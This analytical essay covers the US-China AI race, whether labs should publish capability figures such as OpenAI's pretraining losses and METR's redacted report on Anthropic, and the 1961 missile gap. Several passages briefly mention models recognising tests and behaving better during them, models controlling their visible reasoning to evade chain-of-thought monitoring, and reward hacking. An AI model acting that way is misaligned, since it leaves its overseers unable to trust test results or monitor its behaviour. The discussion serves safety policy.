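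A better reply from those who see action and reaction is that China may stress adoption because it can't win at the frontier. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scaling up models. If so, American export controls helped to produce the priorities that make China look uninterested in a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures reinforce each other, which is also a form of action and reaction, though it appears in trade policy before it appears in models.

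The US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. How Chinese companies used a larger supply of chips would help settle the matter. If they used it mainly to train bigger models, that would suggest scarcity had been holding them back. If they used it mainly to serve customers and factories, that would suggest the published plans are a good guide to what China wants.

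### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race. In a later chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He thinks the story is dangerous because it could become true.

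Richardson's equations show how acting on a false belief about a rival can make the belief true. Suppose each country needs 1 unit for itself, and at first only the United States reacts to the other, adding half of what it thinks China has. China has 1 unit, so the United States would build 1.5 if it knew this. But American officials believe China has 2, so they build 2. Chinese officials then become alarmed and start adding half of what the United States has, which raises China's total from 1 to the 2 that American officials had wrongly believed it had.

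If Chinese officials had taken no notice, China would have stayed at 1. The argument therefore works only if China reacts, or at least can react. Someone who thinks race talk creates races can't also think that states simply follow their own needs.

The people who spread the arms-race story often had something to gain. In 2018, when American senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. OpenAI's submission to the White House on its 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied all its policy proposals to the rivalry. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

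There is less evidence that such talk has changed Chinese behaviour. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the White House released its plan, complained about the plan's opening line, which described a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Such talk could change Chinese behaviour in this way, but this is only one person's remark.

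People who think the race is real can also reply that talk of a race followed real events. Transformer itself traces American fears to China's 2017 plan, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", including competition between companies for scarce researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage according to which the race between the United States and China is largely a fiction, but a race to AGI does exist, mainly between companies based in the United States. If that is right, the critics' argument is strong when applied to China but much weaker when applied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

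### Telling a need from a reaction

Officials who want something because a rival has it can write a requirement to justify it. They can also blame a rival for something they want anyway. In January 2025, Axios reported that senior Biden administration officials had said in background conversations that every move was meant to keep China from winning. In public they had talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs, which did concern them. Sam Altman seems to have done the reverse. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

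Stated reasons are therefore poor evidence in either direction, and because of the identification problem, spending totals won't settle the question either. Dates are more useful, because a requirement that planners wrote before they heard of a rival's programme can't be a reaction to it, though a sudden increase in the requirement's budget afterwards might be. Early drafts are useful for the same reason, especially if they mention the rival and the published version doesn't, or the reverse.

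The size of a programme also helps show its purpose. If a state buys software to clear a backlog of drone video, its orders should level off once the backlog is gone. If orders keep rising whenever a rival buys more, the backlog was not the real reason.

The best evidence of whether a state is reacting to a rival or meeting its own needs is what officials do after learning that they had overestimated the rival. They should cut the programme back if they were reacting, and carry on if they were not. A programme that continues may still serve either the military, which has the same task to do, or a contractor, which has a factory to keep running. Historians of the American missile build-up after 1961 have had to consider both possibilities.

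## The case for publishing capability comparisons

One reason to publish capability comparisons is that officials who overestimate a rival need a better figure to correct the mistake. Published figures can also warn people outside the AI companies of what is coming, and developers who want to limit themselves jointly need a measure they can all use. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about what that measure should be, and each released figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

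### What outsiders can't see

Most people outside the AI companies see only released models, so they may not notice a change of pace until months after it begins. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a recent example. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On thezvi's reading, the data on internal models rule out a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared with no lasting change in pace, which someone who looked only at released models could have argued for.

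The finding surprised specialists too. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Legislators had little chance of guessing better than people who study the question for a living. Even METR's readers didn't have all the information, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its research.

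A law can also fail to cover the models it is meant to cover if lawmakers lack information about them. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. A regulator who relied on that threshold alone would overlook some of the most capable models in the world. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure would put the company at some disadvantage against its competitors, but he thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

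### Weighing the warning against the extra speed

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) concludes that publishing reduces risk, even though information that warns outsiders can also attract investors. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. He wanted the group to share its tests, the results, and descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses. He also favored sharing small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results.

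Christiano's argument starts with the dangers of underestimating AI. A developer that thinks its model is harmless won't spend much on protecting it from theft. It may also assume that the model can't tell a safety test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model recognized. Christiano expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, so they would respond late if the evidence came late. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

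He conceded that publication also speeds up AI development. Investors who learn that models are better than they thought may put in more money, and researchers who learn where models fail can work on those failures. Even so, his "wild guess" was that the benefits are 5 to 10 times larger than this harm.

Christiano thought the cost was small partly because faster progress now can mean slower progress later. Early investment uses up the easy improvements, which leaves less room for growth afterwards. He made a rough estimate for agents built from language models, which are systems that carry out a task by calling a model again and again. Improving them enough to move AI forward by one day in 2023 would, he guessed, give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, since researchers would have real dangers to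 study. The half day returned then makes up exactly for the day lost:

0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

If later days were worth four times as much, the trade would gain one day overall. If no time came back, it would lose the full day. Christiano was sympathetic to any share of time returned from 0 to 0.9, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether extra investment does harm or good. Not every kind of investment can give time back, because speeding up everything by one day makes everything arrive one day sooner. He thought spending on software gave some time back, and more and better chips did the reverse.

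He also considered who learns from publication. The most enthusiastic developers were already short of chips, money and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would add little. Policy seemed to depend more on clear evidence. People who work with language models every day already have a good idea of what the models can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else.

That last point is persuasive for released models, which any competitor can buy and test. It is weaker for internal models, because a rival's researchers can't test those and would learn as much as anyone from a published figure. Christiano's estimate also leaves out rivalry. If a company speeds up because a comparison shows it in second place, that is a further harm, and it could be large if companies react strongly to one another.

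Christiano had another reason not to worry about speeding up agents, which he thought were a fairly safe form of AI because they work in steps that people can follow. In the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, one critic doubted this would last and expected companies to rely more on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another commenter was unsure about agents but thought the benefits of understanding AI justified sharing test results, with care over anything that might reveal how to build better models.

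### Correcting exaggerated fears

Underestimating AI is dangerous, but so is overestimating a rival. In Richardson's equations, overestimating a rival can make a race that would have levelled off escalate indefinitely. A comparison that both sides trust can prevent this.

Americans' beliefs about their lead over China also affect how long they think they can slow down without losing it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's argument that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If the true lead were eight months but officials in Washington believed it was three, they would reject a six-month delay that would have left America in front. A capability comparison they trusted could persuade them to accept the delay.

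Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that figures have much influence of this kind. Evaluations over the past year have consistently ranked Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still describe China as catching up or even winning. Some suspect that the benchmarks miss something, or that China has a secret advantage. Others treat China's ambitions and resources as if they were already capabilities. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, no one had a clear answer.

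Published figures may still have had some effect, since American fears might have been worse without them. But a figure can reassure people only if they trust it and have some idea of what would satisfy them. Officials who had said beforehand that a six-month lead was enough would at least find it awkward to ask for more once they had it.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Developers who agree on a limit need a way to define it and to check whether anyone has crossed it. In some mathematical models, rivals who can observe each other can also sustain restraint that would otherwise collapse. Benchmarks quickly stop being useful because models soon get nearly everything right. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that GPT-4 scored near the maximum on the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that most current benchmarks would be useless for testing those older models.

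He therefore proposed a measure of the training process itself. On 22 November 2026, he published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on OpenAI's website, with the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Companies usually guard pretraining losses as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

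Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which later training turns into a useful assistant. To measure its loss, researchers give the base model text that it did not train on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the log-perplexity is

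L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and the score rises as the probabilities fall. Suppose a line of code ends with "total / count", which makes three tokens:

| Correct next token | Weaker model's probability | Stronger model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| / | 0.2 | 0.25 |
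| count | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Log-perplexity** | (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.69) / 3 = 1.00 | (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77 |

OpenAI's models have improved by about the same amount. The figures below come from a post by Pachocki, who used a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The third column converts each loss L into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−L). This makes the usual assumption that OpenAI also uses natural logarithms.

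| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | New ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

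Small changes in the loss came with large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Outsiders can therefore learn from a loss figure how fast base models are improving, but not what to prepare for.

Knowing the speed is still useful. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, the loss would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities, compared with five or six months at the new rate. A government preparing for those abilities would plan very differently in the two cases,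 and before 22 November it could not know which it faced.

Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the research. But he thought AI could produce many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring was unlikely to keep up. He also expected models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

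He proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not give a number for the first limit.

He admitted that publishing the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The admission makes the disclosure more credible as a safety measure, because a company that only wanted publicity could have announced another benchmark record. It also means that Christiano's point about developers already knowing what models can do doesn't apply here, since OpenAI's competitors did learn something from the disclosure.

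### Making the numbers comparable

A common limit requires scores that mean the same thing at every company. Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity can be used to compare models only on the same data and with the same *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the example, the stronger model's total surprise over the passage is 2.30, which is 0.77 per token for three tokens. If another company's model had the same total but its tokenizer cut the passage into four tokens, the score would be 0.58, although the model would be no better.

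Microsoft soon showed that companies can get around this. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, as thezvi recounts. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so the scores are directly comparable, and Microsoft judged MAI-2 Base to be about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing a model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Other companies would also need shared test data, since most can't expect access to OpenAI's code.

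### Anthropic's reply

Several people urged Anthropic to publish its own models' losses, though thezvi thought securities law might keep the company quiet until 14 December because it had just gone public. But on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and praised OpenAI for sharing data that companies rarely reveal. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because Anthropic measured its losses on its own code.

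Jared Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It misses whatever a model gains after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. To show how much this can be, he set OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

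| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

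These figures are stronger evidence against using loss as the only measure than against using it at all. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had the long training in reasoning that produced o1 and o3. Pachocki had also conceded that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, which is why his proposal referred to other measurements.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the number. Under a limit on loss, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign Z a probability of zero even when Z came next. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite and would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice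 this at once, but changes to the training data or the tokenizer could have subtler effects, and it might be unclear whether they counted as cheating.

He also worried that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to maximise them instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's automated tests give some support to the idea that larger base models are safer by comparison. The misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Claude Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautioned that this is complicated by models' growing ability to recognise tests, since they may behave better during them.

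Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call this unused progress an *overhang*. If the companies later lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. The group still favours the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the delay would allow more time and the companies could improve a flawed standard later. It would prefer a version that also restricted research on new pretraining methods.

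### What the two companies agree on

Kaplan wants developers to combine several measures instead of relying on a single limit on loss. They would test finished models with indexes such as Epoch AI's, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up research. They would also let outside auditors work inside the company, and would wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

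Anthropic had already begun to publish measurements of this kind. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work and played some part in more than 90 percent. In one week of July, safety work used 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development. Figures like these cover things that loss can't, but they depend on a company's judgement of what counts as Claude "leading" work and what counts as safety work.

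Both companies want to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and think developers should publish more about their progress so that they can pace it. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also supported one of the main reasons for Pachocki's proposal. More capable base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan thinks stronger monitoring models could still catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test.

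They disagree mainly about where capability comes from. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly brings them out. If so, a limit on loss would eventually limit everything else, since there would be only so much to bring out, though Kaplan's figures show that this can be a great deal. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AI despite the limit. If they are right, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent what both companies say they want to avoid, unless later training were limited too.

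## The case against publishing capability comparisons

When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses, he accepted that competitors would learn something from them. Opponents of publication think this drawback is often bigger than it looks. Figures meant for regulators also reach rivals, customers and investors, who may push AI companies to go faster.

### How a comparison could speed up AI development

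A ranking increases what developers gain from having the better model. If customers can't tell which of two models is better, few will switch, and neither company has much reason to rush out an improvement. A ranking that customers read and trust makes them readier to switch, and, as in the earlier example of two companies sharing a market, a better model earns its developer far more when customers switch readily. First place also looks the same in an advertisement whether the model leads by one point or ten, so a small improvement can bring as much reward as a large one. Customers could learn some of this by trying the models themselves, though, so the ranking may only make them switch sooner.

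A narrow gap may tempt the developer in second place to sprint. Suppose first place is worth 100 and a sprint costs 20. For a developer one month behind, sprinting raises the chance of winning from 40 to 65 percent, which is worth 25, so it sprints. For a developer a year behind, the chance rises from 2 to 5 percent, which is worth only 3. A developer that thinks it equally likely to be in either position expects to gain 14, and holds back. Telling it that the gap is narrow would start a sprint. But if a sprint cost only 10, the same developer would sprint without any information, and news of a wide gap would stop it. Opponents of publication therefore have their best case when the race is close and sprinting is expensive, which is roughly how things stand among the leading American companies. (Some formal race models also find that information about rivals can raise the risk of disaster.)

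Proof that something is possible can attract imitators even if the developer doesn't explain how it was done. Suppose an approach costs 10 to try, would earn 50 if it worked, and seems to have a 10 percent chance of working. The expected return is only 5, so companies have little reason to try it. Then one company announces that it has succeeded. A second company now puts its own chance at 60 percent. Even if coming second halves the reward to 25, its expected return is 15, which is more than the cost. OpenAI's o1 had something like this effect on DeepSeek.

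Details of how a developer made progress save imitators even more time, because they also show which approaches to skip. If ten approaches look equally promising and each takes a month to test, a company will need five and a half months on average to find the one that works, compared with one month for a company that already knows which one it is.

### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that the effects of openness depend on what developers are open about. He considered source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably still be good in the longer term, but openness about source code, science and "possibly" capability could tighten the competition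 around the time advanced AI arrives.

He worried that the winner of a tight race might be unable to use any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and wants to spend four months on safety work. It can do so and still be first. If it has published its methods and its lead has shrunk to three months, it must drop part of the safety work or risk losing its place.

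Openness about capability can also shrink the lead, but only if rivals, or their customers and investors, care about the comparison. A company that ignored its competitors would have no use for the news that one of them had scored three points more. It would still adopt a free improvement to its training methods, because the improvement would help it serve its own customers. Publishing methods therefore speeds up rivals whichever view of AI races is right, while the effect of publishing capabilities depends on how people react, which is a good reason for Bostrom's "possibly".

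He also saw benefits in openness about science and code. Openness could make it harder for a small group to keep advanced AI to itself, and it could speed up development enough for people alive now to benefit. Someone who cares equally about all future generations has less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a disaster, so two people could agree on every effect of openness and still disagree about whether it is desirable.

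### METR's report on Anthropic

Anthropic had to decide what to disclose when it let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, also held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of data requests.

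The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This fits METR's overall estimate of a doubling, which applies only to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

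METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research now accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 percent, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is much more than the doubling in the pace of progress, and METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. A rival that saw only the productivity estimate might be much more alarmed than one that saw only the change in the pace of progress.

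METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods), key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

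Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

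METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, given how much depended on the answers. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it. Their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information. Outside experts might have changed it again, but they can't see the hidden evidence.

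Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It deserves credit for disclosing its possible conflicts of interest, but the disclosures don't replace the evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

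### Level, rate and method

A publication about AI progress can reveal a system's *level* (how capable it is), the *rate* at which a developer is improving, and the *method* the developer used. Each can be useful to different people.

| What it reveals | Example from the METR report | Who could use it to go faster | Who could use it to be safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores of unreleased models | Rivals close enough to overtake; investors choosing a company | Regulators deciding which models to test; people who defend computer systems |
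| Rate | The estimate of 1.9 times | Rivals who had thought they were keeping up; officials seeking money for a national project | Legislators and safety researchers working out how long they have; parties to an agreement to slow down |
| Method | The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress | Any developer with enough chips and staff | Auditors judging whether the acceleration will last; researchers checking whether a new method makes models harder to monitor |

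A company may worry more when a rival starts improving faster than when the rival's capabilities are already high. Suppose a follower is six months behind and both companies are improving at the same speed, until the leader doubles its own. Measured in progress at the old speed, the gap grows to 12 months after half a year and 18 months after a full year. A follower that learns of the change at once can respond while the gap is still six months, but perhaps only by cutting corners. However, legislators need the same early notice, because a capability they expected in two years will now arrive in one.

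Details of methods help imitators most, and relatively few people need them for safety. An auditor has to know whether progress came from a technique whose gains will soon run out, but a legislator mostly needs the auditor's answer. This suggests publishing capability levels and rates of progress, and showing methods in confidence to people who can check them. Anthropic did something close to this with METR.

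In practice, though, the three are hard to separate. Other developers can already learn where to look from METR's public finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration and that AI probably caused most of it. And because judging whether Anthropic's progress will stay fast requires knowing what made it fast, withholding the method also withholds much of the evidence for any forecast. McCandlish's "roadmap" and the evidence METR wanted to show were probably largely the same material.

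### Whether secrecy keeps anything from rivals

The most common reply to the case against publication is that rivals already know what the comparisons would reveal. Companies test each other's released models and hire each other's researchers. Someone like Coxon, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, still knows which approaches failed at OpenAI. Pachocki had also said publicly that OpenAI was focused on using AI to speed up AI research, so that possibility was no secret. If competitors know most of what Anthropic redacted, the redactions mainly kept it from the public.

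But a rival that knows an approach works may still not know how much each part of it contributed. If it had measurements of the gains from a dozen changes, it could skip the weak ones and spend its computing power on the rest. METR's list of redacted material suggests that the material included such measurements. Outsiders can't judge how valuable they would have been without reading them.

Secrecy may mostly protect profits. McCandlish said openly that the information was commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. A commercial motive doesn't prove the safety argument false, because the same information can be both a trade secret and dangerous to share. But it does mean Anthropic would have wanted some of these redactions even if they did nothing for safety.

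Anthropic withheld some information that would have taught competitors nothing about how to build a model. In August, it told the public in a risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes its statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording wasn't plainly false, but it left out this uncertainty.

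The omission also concerned safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. A detailed breakdown might have revealed research priorities, but a single percentage would not have helped anyone train a better model, and Anthropic has published such a figure for one week in July. An outside check would have made that figure more believable.

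Officials could see more of the evidence without competitors seeing it. thezvi, who wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If legislators kept the full report confidential, they could ask their own experts whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly and whether each redaction protected a method that others could copy, which only Anthropic has judged so far.

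## The missile gap, a published comparison that was wrong

For several years, politicians, generals and journalists warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, American officials learned that they had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. If fear of the gap was driving the American missile programme, the programme should have shrunk after this discovery.

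### How officials came to believe in a gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first two Sputnik satellites soon afterwards. That December, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might even be on a "crash" basis. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history by two CIA analysts, dates the controversy from this estimate. The Soviet tests had succeeded, but the intelligence analysts misjudged how many missiles would follow.

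Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. That year the US defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviets could destroy America's retaliatory forces. Several influential senators backed the generals, including John Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap. The columnist Joseph Alsop also promoted the idea.

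In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap. He explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators suspected a trick and questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for most of a day about why the method had changed. Both kinds of estimate can be made in good faith. If a country has factories that could make 300 missiles but orders only 30, then 300 is a correct estimate of what it could build but far too high as a forecast of what it will have.

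The detailed forecasts were secret. They appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the agencies wrote jointly, though any agency could record a dissent. The table shows how many operational Soviet ICBM launchers the agencies expected. Most of the figures come from Parkinson and Potter, but the August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

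| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| **Actual number** | | **4** | **91** |

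### Why the agencies disagreed

The highest forecasts came from the Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet missile force. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a study for the CIA and the Kennedy Library, argues that all the services knew the forecasts would affect their shares of the defence budget. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, made the lowest forecasts, and these were the most accurate. An agency's interest in a figure is therefore a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

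Self-interest also can't explain the CIA's forecast of 150, since the CIA had no missile force to pay for. Its analysts saw that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon that needed enormous support facilities, and its fuel had to stay so cold that crews couldn't leave it in the missile for long. The Soviets chose to deploy very few and wait for a smaller successor.

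In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by the following July, but when it met again in August there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate". The CIA's Roland Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen activity on anything like that scale. The Air Force replied that the search must be missing it, and nobody could prove otherwise because much of the Soviet Union had never been photographed.

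American secrecy also helped the error persist. The Air Force did not share its long list of suspected launch sites with the joint committee on missile intelligence until the committee formally asked for it. A working group then examined about 95 possible locations and could confirm only one, the already known test range. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph two of the suspected complexes, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

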